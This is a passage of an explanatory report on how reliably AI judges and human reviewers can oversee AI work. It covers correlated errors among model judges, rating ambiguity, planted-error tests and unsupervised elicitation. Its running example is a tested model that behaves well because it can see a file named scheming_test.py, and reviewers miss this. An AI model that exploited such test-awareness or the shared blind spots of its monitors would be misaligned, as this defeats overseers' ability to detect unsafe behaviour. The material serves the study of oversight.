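A later experiment is less convincing. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses 25 pairs of chatbot answers from the benchmark MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4 and by the combined vote of the benchmark's creators. GPT-4 chose the first answer 4 times, the second 18 times and a tie 3 times, while the creators' counts were 5, 10 and 10. The paper reports that the alarm would go off for any standard above 46% on all three kinds of comparison.

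The published counts don't support that figure. Suppose the first answer was really better in 6 pairs and the second in 15, with 4 ties. GPT-4 could have judged 4 of the 6, all 15 and 3 of the 4 correctly, and the authors 5 of the 6, 10 of the 15 and all 4. Both would be at least two-thirds accurate on every kind of comparison, so a 50% standard shouldn't set off the alarm. The counts rule out only standards above two-thirds. Both graders did fall below 50% on one kind of comparison when Corrada-Emmanuel scored them against the majority view of human experts, but their totals alone don't prove it. The mistake seems to be in this calculation, not in the method, which gave a sound result on the arithmetic problems.

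The simplest form of the alarm uses only each judge's totals, so it can miss obvious conflicts. If two judges each accept 50 of 100 outputs, their totals match even if they accepted opposite halves. Corrada-Emmanuel describes a stronger version that would catch this conflict because it also counts how often each pair of verdicts occurs on the same item.

No version of the alarm can catch inaccurate judges who always agree, because two judges with identical verdicts might both be right every time or both be wrong every time. The three reviewers who missed the file name disagree in pairs on 25.6% of the analyses, which proves that no two of them are both more than 87.2% accurate. An alarm set at 90% would go off, but one set at 80% might not, even though the reviewers' real accuracy is 64%. The alarm gives an upper limit on accuracy, and that limit is looser when judges share more of their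 mistakes.

### Disagreement when nobody is wrong

Judges may also disagree because the question has no single right answer. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that his alarm shows only that no answer key exists on which every judge meets the standard. This could be because some judge is inaccurate or because the test has no correct key. Human experts on MT-Bench agree about 80% of the time. If every comparison has a correct answer, a typical pair of experts can't both be more than 90% accurate. That limit can't be used to judge the experts' competence if some comparisons have no correct answer.

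*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes such a case in the grading of Thai bar exam essays. Three examiners and three language models agreed about which legal citation a candidate had failed to name but disagreed about the mark, because the regulation didn't specify which band such an answer belonged in. On all three disputed answers, one examiner took the strict reading, the other two gave marks in the upper band, and the models gave marks in the middle. The study attributes the disagreement to the rubric and regards both of the examiners' readings as consistent with the regulation. More time or a better critic would not have made the graders' marks agree.

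Similar problems arise with more ordinary ratings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that the question of whether a text is toxic, helpful or even factual can have several correct answers, depending on how the rater interprets the instructions. Goldfarb and colleagues treat persistent disagreement among their experts as a likely sign that the standard is badly defined, and they revise it. They also allow for "reasonable pluralism", in which experts understand the standard but disagree at a deeper level. In those cases they consult a larger group and take a majority vote if that group can't agree.

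*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* offers a formal way to separate missing information from real ambiguity. Let $X$ be the input and $Y$ the target output. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about $Y$ in bits, and the mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much of that uncertainty $X$ removes. The paper defines a task's reliability ceiling as

$$R^*=\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)},\qquad 1-R^*=\delta_r+\delta_u.$$

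Here $\delta_r$ is the share of the uncertainty that obtainable information would remove. No information would remove the remaining share, $\delta_u$, because the answer depends on something like taste that has no fixed value. The paper applies this definition to text that a model generates, but it also applies to a judge's verdict, because a verdict is also an output.

Suppose two reasonable standards for accepting an output conflict on 30% of outputs, and half of all verdicts are acceptances. For each output, each judge picks one of the standards as if by coin flip and applies it correctly. The verdict has 1 bit of uncertainty before we know the output and 0.3 bits on average afterward, so $R^*$ is 0.7. Two such judges agree 85% of the time. The three-judge formula would give an accuracy of 92%, which would set off an alarm set at 95% even though no judge has made a mistake. If one such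 judge wrote an answer key, another would score only 85% against it.

The paper also proves that if a task allows several legitimate answers and a benchmark scores each output by exact match with one of them, drawn at random, models' scores on two independent runs can't be perfectly correlated. Some of the difference between models' scores comes from which answer the benchmark drew.

To find out why agreement is low, the company could give the judges more information and measure again. If the 30% conflict arose only because nobody had said which standard to use, naming one would raise agreement from 85% to 100%, and the whole gap would have been $\delta_r$ in the paper's terms. If agreement stays low after the judges have all the relevant information, the task may be fuzzy in Leike's sense, or the judges may be unable to use the information. Asking the judges for their reasons can help distinguish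 these two cases. The Thai graders named the same missing citation, so they had evidently understood the answer. Reviewers who give incompatible accounts of what an analysis did probably haven't understood it.

A clearer standard can also raise agreement without making the verdicts better. If the company told its reviewers to accept every analysis whose code reproduces the reported numbers, they would agree almost perfectly, but they would also accept the analysis with scheming_test.py in its appendix.

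## Errors that judges share

Giving each of the company's three reviewers a separate AI critic, as in the earlier example, achieves very little if the critics are copies of the same model. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models, which accepted or rejected items with known answers. Each model voted several times on every item, with some randomness in its answers. Its errors hardly changed from one vote to the next, with a typical estimated correlation of 1.00. Taking the majority of three votes from one model barely reduced the loss from its mistakes.

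Different models, or different people, should be more independent than copies of one model. How much more independent they are depends on what causes them to make the same mistakes.

### Why judges make the same mistakes

AI companies train their models on much of the same public text, so models from different companies can learn the same false claims. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, offers this as one reason why models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made similar forecasting errors. Two other possible reasons are that the companies all train on human ratings, which may encourage the same habits, and that the models have similar architectures. Spiro did not test these explanations against one another.

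People who consult the same assistant can make the same mistake without speaking to each other. If several people asked a persuasive adviser like the one in Rahman and colleagues' experiment about the same claim, they would tend to make the same errors.

The wording or layout of a question can also mislead a whole panel. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 models choose the better of two answers, showing each pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B favoured one position by about 69% to 31%. Judges with the same preference would share an error whenever they saw the answers in the same order. Similarly, if the company asks its reviewers only whether the results support the conclusion, they may all fail to ask which file names the tested model could read.

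Human biases are another source of shared errors, and models may learn them from human writing. Spiro compared how much people and models overestimated the probability of events in five subject areas. On questions settled before ChatGPT's release, the human and model overestimates had a correlation of 0.87. With only five areas, this could be due to chance (p = 0.053), and on later questions the correlation was −0.28.

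### Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement

Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so a measure of shared error has to remove that part of their agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) does this for multiple-choice questions with Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA).

Suppose two models each get 70% of a set of four-option questions right. Both are right on 60% of the questions, and only one is right on 20%. They pick the same wrong option on 15% and different wrong options on the remaining 5%.

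The first step is to calculate observed agreement. For each question, we multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. We then average the result over all the questions:

$$c_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\;\sum_{o\in O(x)}p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions and $O(x)$ is the set of options for question $x$. If each model puts all its probability on one option, this is the share of questions on which the models' answers match (75% in the example).

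The second step is to calculate how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. Let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. Goel and colleagues assume that an independent model would spread its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options, so chance agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}.$$

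In the example, this is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × ⅓ = 52%. The last step has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}=\frac{0.75-0.52}{1-0.52}\approx0.48.$$

A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would. An older measure, error consistency, would give 0.52 here because it counts any two wrong answers as a match, even when they differ.

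CAPA also works for accept-or-reject verdicts, where it is identical to error consistency. Pairs of the three reviewers who missed the file name agreed on 74.4% of the analyses, and the reviewers were 64% accurate, so their CAPA is 0.44. Calculating CAPA requires an answer key, because the same verdicts would have given a CAPA of 0.05 if the reviewers had been right whenever all three agreed.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models' answers on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models had higher CAPA, so their mistakes overlapped more than their accuracy alone would explain. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main cause.

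Overlapping mistakes also distort grading. When nine models graded the written answers of 39 others without an answer key, each gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right but 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% vs. 41%).

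The same study found that when a weak model labelled training data for a stronger one, the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. In bootstrapping, where each model supervises its successor, this means that each generation will gain less from the previous one's labels if their mistakes become increasingly similar.

### How often errors coincide

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, it was 42%, compared with about 13% at random. More accurate models again had more errors in common, even if they came from different companies.

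These baselines are somewhat too low, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key also matter. Suppose 5% of the key's entries are wrong and two models are really 95% accurate, with independent errors. They would give the same answer on about 90% of the questions that both appear to get wrong, because most of those answers would actually be right. Two models with 60% accuracy would agree on about 37%. A faulty key could therefore explain some of the rise in shared error with accuracy, but probably not all of the rise that Goel and colleagues found, because they chose questions on which leading models still made many real mistakes.

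Li and Hai's experiment is closer to a reviewer's job. The models checked factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, programs, and answers that might repeat common misconceptions. In two of the four tasks, the wrong items contained planted errors, so a faulty answer key is less likely to explain the shared errors there. For openly available models from different families, the average correlation was 0.58 on right items and 0.60 on wrong ones.

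These are latent correlations. Li and Hai assume that each verdict depends on whether a hidden score falls above or below the judge's threshold, and they estimate the correlation between two judges' scores. The verdicts are less correlated than the scores. For two judges who are 80% accurate, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between their errors. Both would be wrong on about 10% of items, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

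Spiro reports a higher figure for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which had since been resolved. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models work as "a single oracle with noise".

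The correlation doesn't justify this conclusion by itself, because both errors in a pair contain the same outcome. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters choose their probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the events. If their forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.25, the correlation between their errors is

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.25^2}=0.8,$$

where the first 0.25 is the variance of the outcome. Two forecasters with no knowledge and nothing in common would thus have a higher correlation than the three models. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, taken from other research, but the comparison is fair only if that research defined errors in the same way. A better sign of a common bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

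### The effective number of judges

A correlation is easier to interpret as a number of independent judges. If $n$ judges' errors have the same variance, and every pair of judges has the same correlation $r$, then averaging their judgements multiplies the variance of the error by $(1+(n-1)r)/n$. Averaging $m$ independent judges would multiply it by $1/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

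$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

With three judges and $r=0.77$, it is 3/2.54, or about 1.2.

| Correlation between errors | Three judges | Ten judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.37 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

If judges' errors have a correlation of $r$, the effective number of independent judges can't exceed $1/r$, however many join the panel. Hossain and colleagues estimated that ten AI judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.2.

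The formula assumes that every pair of judges has the same correlation. This is reasonable for the three forecasting models, whose pairs ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, but not for a panel of two copies of one model and an unrelated third. The average correlation in that panel is one third, which gives an effective number of 1.8, but a company that counted the two copies as one judge would have the equivalent of two independent judges. The formula also does not account for any average bias that the judges share, such as the forecasting models' tendency to predict "yes".

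The formula describes averages, and majority votes need a different calculation. For judges with the same accuracy $p$ (above one half) and the same latent correlation $\rho$, Li and Hai give the error rate that a majority vote approaches as the committee grows:

$$\varepsilon_\infty=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With 80% accuracy and a latent correlation of 0.6, the limit is about 14%. An unlimited committee would remove less than a third of a single judge's errors.

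### Panels of models and panels of people

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked three senior law students and three AI models to rate GPT-5.4's legal reasoning on 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models agreed with one another more than the students did on how comprehensive the reasoning was (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), but not on how concise it was (0.08 against 0.11). The models' ratings for comprehensiveness correlated only weakly with the students' average (between 0.16 and 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the models followed a consistent pattern of their own that did not match human judgement.

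The low alpha among the students is partly misleading. Their ratings for comprehensiveness were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but nearly all of them were near the top of the scale, where chance agreement is high. The students' average is also a noisy standard for evaluating the models. By the usual formula for the reliability of an average, an alpha of 0.09 means that even a judge who knew what the three students' ratings had in common would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with their average, which is not far above the best model's 0.33.

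A medical study has clearer evidence of shared error, although it covers only 50 responses. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) took a set of health conversations and deleted the second half of the last message in each. AI systems then replied, and four model judges and two independent clinicians decided whether each reply dealt appropriately with the missing information. The stricter clinician approved 52% of the replies, the other clinician approved 70%, and the model judges approved between 66% and 84%. All four model judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other one.

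By the stricter clinician's verdicts, 24 replies were wrong, and each of the four model judges accepted between 9 and 17 of them. If the judges' errors were independent, they would have unanimously accepted about two of the wrong replies, but they accepted eight. By the other clinician's verdicts, they unanimously accepted five wrong replies, compared with about one expected if errors were independent. The clinicians agreed on only 74% of the replies, so neither set of verdicts is a secure answer key, but by either set, the models wrongly accepted the same replies far more often than expected by chance.

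A single judge can also be consistent and wrong. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts when they repeated a test, but both strongly favoured one position. The researchers had set the models to minimise randomness, so high repeatability was nearly guaranteed and is little evidence of quality.

Norman and colleagues also report that the 21 models matched human preferences on the benchmark MT-Bench 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement. For the model with the highest kappa, this explanation would require chance agreement of 69%, which is hard to reconcile with the balanced labels the paper describes. Part of the gap probably comes from ties, which the raw agreement figures leave out.

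### Using different models as judges

The most obvious remedy is to use judges from different model families. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested this for a single checker by calculating how much more accurate a producer's answers would become if the producer kept trying until the checker accepted one. The improvement was usually smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the checker came from another family. A checker accepted more wrong solutions the more its own solutions resembled the producer's. A second check also adds little for some reasoning models, because they already check their work as they solve a problem. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their outputs.

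Those results concern how similar a checker is to a producer. A panel's checkers also need to differ from one another, and the evidence that mixing model families achieves this is weaker. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, coming from the same company made two models only 2 to 7 percentage points more likely to give the same wrong answer. Li and Hai found no clear effect of family on wrong items after adjusting for ability and task. A company should still avoid using copies of one model, but three models from different companies may make many of the same mistakes.

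Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, examined whether a checker has to be stronger than the producer or merely different. They had a second model read the first model's answer, measured how low a probability it assigned to the words, and treated low probability as a warning of error. On MMLU, a wrong answer triggered a stronger warning than a right one about 73% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance and about 60% using the first model's uncertainty about its own answer. A bigger difference in accuracy between the two models didn't detectably improve the warning, and pairs of similar size from different families did best.

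On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, a stronger checker did help. The figure was 78% for pairs of models that differed widely in accuracy and 59% for pairs that differed little. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B, which was almost equally accurate, the figure was 42%, worse than chance. Gorbett and Jana suggest that two models of similar ability may lack the same knowledge.

The study's results on MMLU don't show that a weaker supervisor can check a stronger system, because no checker in the study was less accurate than the model it checked. In the best of the highlighted MMLU pairs, the two models were the same size, but the checker was 72% accurate and the producer 56%. All the models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

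A company can also change how many votes it requires. In Afrasyab's study, GPT-5.5 alone accepted 17 of the replies that the stricter clinician had rejected, and requiring all four judges to approve reduced this to eight. Li and Hai chose voting thresholds to suit the costs of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an item. This reduced the average loss from 60.3 to 52.5 on their scale, and accounting for the measured correlations reduced it to 50.8. They also show that a unanimous vote to accept can be weak evidence of quality if judges' errors are more strongly correlated on wrong outputs than on right ones.

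### Changing the help that people get

Researchers in radiology and pathology measure agreement among people who share an AI assistant. In these reader studies, several doctors interpret the same images with and without the same software. The results may not carry over to a chatbot that discusses a forty-page analysis, which is very different from software that marks a suspicious spot on a scan.

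Spiro looked for indirect signs that Metaculus users were consulting the same AI assistant. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, the crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they may have done so because they were moving towards the truth. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the crowd's forecasts don't show who had consulted a model.

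To reduce an assistant's influence, one reviewer's assistant can argue for accepting an output while another's argues for rejecting it. In a made-up example, an assistant persuades a reviewer 40% of the time, and an unpersuaded reviewer is right 80% of the time. If two reviewers share an assistant that argues for the wrong verdict, both will be wrong 27% of the time. If their assistants take opposite sides, this falls to 6%.

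This protection lowers reviewers' accuracy if the assistant is usually right. If the shared assistant argues for the right verdict on 90% of outputs, reviewers who use it will be 84% accurate, while those with opposing assistants will average 68%. Letting every reviewer hear both sides, as in a debate, avoids giving half of them only the wrong argument. But opposing assistants built on the same model may both overlook the file name.

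A company could also have some randomly chosen reviewers work without an assistant, as a control group. Suppose unassisted reviewers agree with each other on 70% of analyses and assisted reviewers on 90%. If the assistant has made reviewers more accurate and their errors are independent, an assisted and an unassisted reviewer should agree on about 78%, according to the formula that converts agreement into accuracy. If they still agree on only about 70%, the assistant has probably led its users to the same verdicts without making them more accurate. However, a control group can't reveal mistakes that reviewers make both with and without the assistant.

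## Measuring tasks that have no answer key

If every reviewer makes the same mistake, with or without an assistant, only an answer key could reveal it. Someone must already know the right answers to write a key, but the AI company most wants to measure its reviewers on questions that nobody can answer yet, such as whether its newest model is honest.

The company can measure its reviewers on a substitute task and argue that the result carries over to the real one. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if nobody can evaluate performance on the real task, nobody can directly measure whether the result carries over. The company has to rely on assumptions, which differ from one substitute to another.

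### Answers that somebody else has

Sandwiching uses one of Bowkis and colleagues' stand-ins, a task that experts can judge and non-experts can't. It measures how far help can make up for knowledge that the experts have and the non-experts lack. The result applies to people reviewing a very capable AI system only if their disadvantage resembles a novice's disadvantage against an expert. A novice in contract law lacks facts and methods that a textbook could supply, but someone reviewing the AI system may lack concepts that nobody has written down. The experts' answer key also contains any mistakes they made.

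The other stand-in is research that finished after the AI's training data ends. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the documents, meeting notes and code from partway through a completed project and comparing its progress with the human researchers' progress. Reviewers could then judge the agent's conclusions without knowing how the project turned out. This measures judgement on real, messy research, but it only works if the published result is right. Finished projects are also more likely to involve questions that somebody managed to settle.

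A model can have trained on the papers a preprint cites even if the preprint itself appeared after the model's training data ended. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in 30 preprints submitted after the training cutoff of every model they used. Some of the errors misdescribed cited papers. In machine learning, three systems that did not have to look up the cited papers still caught 58% to 60% of these errors. In astrophysics, no such system caught more than 27%. The researchers think the models knew the machine-learning literature better.

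There are also fewer suitable projects for each new model, because its training data ends later. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier cut-off dates, but these models' mistakes tend to be easier to catch, so a reviewer's score on their work would probably be too high.

### Planted errors

An experimenter can also plant errors in sound outputs and count how many of them the reviewers find. This takes fairly little effort, and the experimenter knows where each error is. But it only measures how well reviewers catch the errors that somebody thought to plant. If those are easier to find than natural errors, the detection rate will overstate how well reviewers catch natural ones.

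*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared real and planted bugs on 42 hardware designs. Each design came with a correct version, a version containing a real bug made by an AI code generator, and a version with one operator changed on purpose. Twelve language models judged each version separately, giving 504 verdicts on real bugs and 504 on planted ones. They missed 28 real bugs (5.6%) but only nine planted ones (1.8%). A company that estimated its miss rate from the planted bugs would have got about a third of the real rate. Mahmud suggests the planted bugs were easier to catch because a changed operator is a single visible slip, while a generator's bug sits in code written to look right.

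The pooled result looks more certain than it is because the 504 verdicts cover only 42 designs, but the difference was in the same direction for ten of the twelve models. Natural errors also need a careful answer key. Before the comparison, Mahmud found that six supposed bugs in the wider collection were only quirks of the simulator. Those six had accounted for half of the apparent misses in that collection.

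The experimenter can make planted errors harder to find, but then the score depends on how hard they choose to make them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models caught nearly all of the first set, so it was useless for comparing them. Litvak then made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information instead of inserting mistakes, and the best system caught 71. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Neither the first set's score nor the later 71% estimates performance on real papers, because nobody knows which errors real papers contain or how often.

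Litvak considers estimating the natural mix of error types from the detection rates. If a system catches 10% of planted errors of some type, one could assume that real papers contain ten times as many errors of that type as the system finds. This fails for types that no system catches, and it assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which is in doubt.

Planted errors can also be easier to detect than natural ones. An author who makes a mistake writes the rest of the paper to fit it, but an error inserted afterwards may contradict the surrounding text. *FLAWS* (2025), which presents 713 errors that language models inserted into research papers, lists avoiding such traces among the main difficulties. Skill with planted errors may also carry over poorly to natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that models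 trained on planted mistakes in multiplication did more than 40 percentage points worse on mistakes that a model had made naturally. The experiment tested models correcting their own work, so it is only indirect evidence about reviewers.

One remedy is to collect the producer's own mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) surveys 58 studies of errors made by automated checkers used in training. It recommends measuring a checker on the outputs of the model it will train, and also probing it adversarially. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar exercise for research, in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a set of papers and another team tries to find the errors with AI help.

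The company could rename a file in an otherwise sound analysis to scheming_test.py and count how many reviewers notice. But only someone who already knew that file names matter would think to plant this error.

### Outcomes that arrive later

Some questions that can't be checked now can be checked later. Reviewers could estimate the chance that an experiment will replicate or that a model will pass a test next year, and the company could score those estimates when the results arrive. This measures judgement on questions that were open when the reviewers answered them. The score indicates how well they judge work with no answer key only if the outcome depends on whether the work was right and the company sees the outcome regardless of the reviewers' verdict. If the company drops every project that its reviewers reject, it never learns which rejections were mistakes.

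Replication doesn't always meet the first condition. If another team reruns the agent's experiment with its original files, the tested model can again see the filename scheming_test.py and behave well, so the unsound result will replicate.

Citations and acceptance decisions depend even less on correctness. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) paired well-received and poorly received submissions to two machine-learning conferences from 2021 and 2022. The best AI review system made more comments on the poorly received paper in 83% of pairs (95% confidence interval 73% to 91%). Nguyen and colleagues call citations, awards and review scores noisy proxies for quality. The models may also have learned in training which of these papers became well known.

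A correction or retraction is a better sign that the work was wrong. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of errors that authors later acknowledged or that led to retractions. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested AI review on 29 of these errors, from 26 papers in mathematics and computer science. One call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them, and a system that ran the model many times on different parts of each paper found 89.7%.

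These are natural errors that the authors had missed, which makes them better evidence than planted ones. But the collection includes only errors that somebody eventually found. Those that nobody has found yet are probably harder to detect, so the detection rate for all errors in such papers may be much lower than 89.7%.

Late outcomes have two further drawbacks for a company that must decide now. The company may have replaced the producer by the time the outcomes arrive. And if it is deciding whether a model is safe to deploy, the outcome that settles the question may be the harm it wanted to prevent.

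### From easier tasks to harder ones

The company could measure reviewers' accuracy on tasks of increasing difficulty and extrapolate to tasks without an answer key. Suppose that reviewers have a balanced accuracy of 90% on analyses that take an expert one hour to check, 85% at two hours and 80% at four. If accuracy keeps falling by five points with each doubling, it will be 70% at sixteen hours. But if the longest analyses rest on a concept that the reviewers don't understand, accuracy on those could drop to 50% even though the first three measurements were the same. The extrapolation works only if the same thing makes tasks hard over the whole range. The company also needs a way to rate the difficulty of tasks that nobody can judge.

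Researchers can grade planted errors by difficulty. Zubeldia and colleagues planted subtle, clear and blatant errors, and nearly every system's average detection rate rose from subtle to blatant. However, their subtle errors included typos and small discrepancies in a decimal place, which a reviewer might notice and not bother to mention. We can learn little from such a scale about an error like the file name, which is hard to see and ruins the result, because the subtlest errors on the scale are often the least important.

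### Why tidy test data flatter a checker

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods meant for tasks that people can't judge. Easy-to-hard generalization trains a model on easy tasks with known answers and then uses it on harder ones. Unsupervised elicitation uses no answers and looks for a pattern inside the model that behaves like truth. Both methods turn the model into a checker that gives each claim a truth score. The researchers had answer keys, which they withheld from these methods and used to score the results.

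The experiments used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and no training beyond pretraining. Some methods prompt the model to judge whether a claim is true and compare the probabilities of the two answers. In one of these, bootstrapping, the model labels some examples, its labels go into the next prompt, and the process repeats several times.

Other methods train a probe on the model's internal activations. The researchers attached a positive and a negative answer to each claim and recorded the activations for each version. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction in which the two versions get confident and opposite scores. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the differences between the two versions' activations vary most. The researchers trained the easy-to-hard probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. For comparison,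 they also gave some prompts and probes the correct labels.

Earlier tests of such methods mostly used tidy data. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that were untidy in three ways.

**Another feature can stand out more than truth.** In one test, the model had to pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem from two options. Adding to the prompt that a professor agreed with one solution, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and a different tense by less than two. In another test, the task was to judge whether political statements from a fact-checking website were factually correct. Every method except combinations of PCA probes gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy. When the task was to identify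 sexually explicit comments from a news site, most methods gave labels that matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness.

**Nearly all the examples are of one kind.** The researchers used sequences of computer commands from an AI agent, some of which downloaded and ran malware. They scored each method by AUROC, the share of pairs of one safe and one malicious sequence that it ranks in the right order. Chance is 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that used them scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which didn't use them, scored 0.87 with the larger model but 0.67 with the smaller one. Imbalance doesn't always hurt. On the mathematics problems, the unsupervised probes did worse after seeing only correct solutions, but as well as usual or better after seeing only incorrect ones.

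**Some questions have no answer.** The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling scores to the opinions. If $G$ is the set of scores for the solutions and $P$ the set for the opinions, with means $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$, their measure of relative confidence is

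$$\frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}.$$

Relative confidence is close to 1 if the opinions all get about the average score of the solutions, and 0.5 if both sets of scores have the same distribution. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 0.6. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, explains that the bootstrapped prompts came to treat every liberal answer as correct. Some other methods had mainly learned to tell mathematics from politics.

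The researchers hoped to do better either by combining many probes or by training one probe on both labelled easy tasks and unlabelled hard ones. Each method sometimes helped, but neither did so reliably.

These results explain why tests on tidy data can overstate how well a method will work on messier data. Benchmark builders usually pick questions with definite answers, include equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, and keep the style of the solutions similar. Truth is then one of the few things that vary, so a method that finds the most obvious pattern has a good chance of finding truth. The company's analyses may vary more in how confidently they are written than in whether their results are sound. Almost all of them may be sound, and some of their conclusions may be matters of opinion. The company also can't make its hard cases tidy, because it would have to know the answers first.

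The study used models that are small by current standards and that answered without reasoning first, and the researchers didn't test methods that retrain the whole model. They also acknowledge that mixing school mathematics with politics is unrealistic. The exact losses are therefore weak evidence of how a strong checker would perform today. The more lasting concern is what Canavan and colleagues call silent failure, in which a method learns the wrong feature and nothing reveals the mistake because the real setting has no answer key.

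### How many errors a test needs

Even a perfect substitute gives an imprecise result if it contains few errors. If reviewers catch a share $d$ of $n$ independent planted errors, the 95% margin is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d(1-d)}{n}}.$$

With 50 planted errors and a measured detection rate of 75%, the margin of error is about 12 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 63% to 87%. Cutting the margin to three points would take about 800 errors. Two tests with 50 errors each would often fail to detect a fall from 85% to 75%, because the margin on the difference is about 16 points. Even if reviewers caught all 50 errors, they could still miss nearly 6% of such errors in general.

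Jayaram and colleagues' test included only 29 errors, so its results are even more uncertain. The 95% interval is about 36% to 74% for the single call and 73% to 98% for the full system.

Errors in the same paper may also be similarly easy or hard to catch, so they can provide less information than the formula assumes. Zubeldia and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole papers. Claude Opus 4.7 with detailed instructions caught 53% of 177 errors in astrophysics papers. Their margin of error for that result was nine points, compared with seven from the formula.

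Planting more errors makes the estimated catch rate more precise, but doesn't make the planted errors resemble natural ones. If reviewers catch 90% of planted errors and 60% of natural ones, a test with 10,000 planted errors will give a precise estimate of about 90%, which is 30 percentage points too high for natural errors.

### The limit in *The Verification Tax*

The company may also want to test its reviewers' calibration. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) derives a limit on how precisely anyone can measure calibration when errors are rare.

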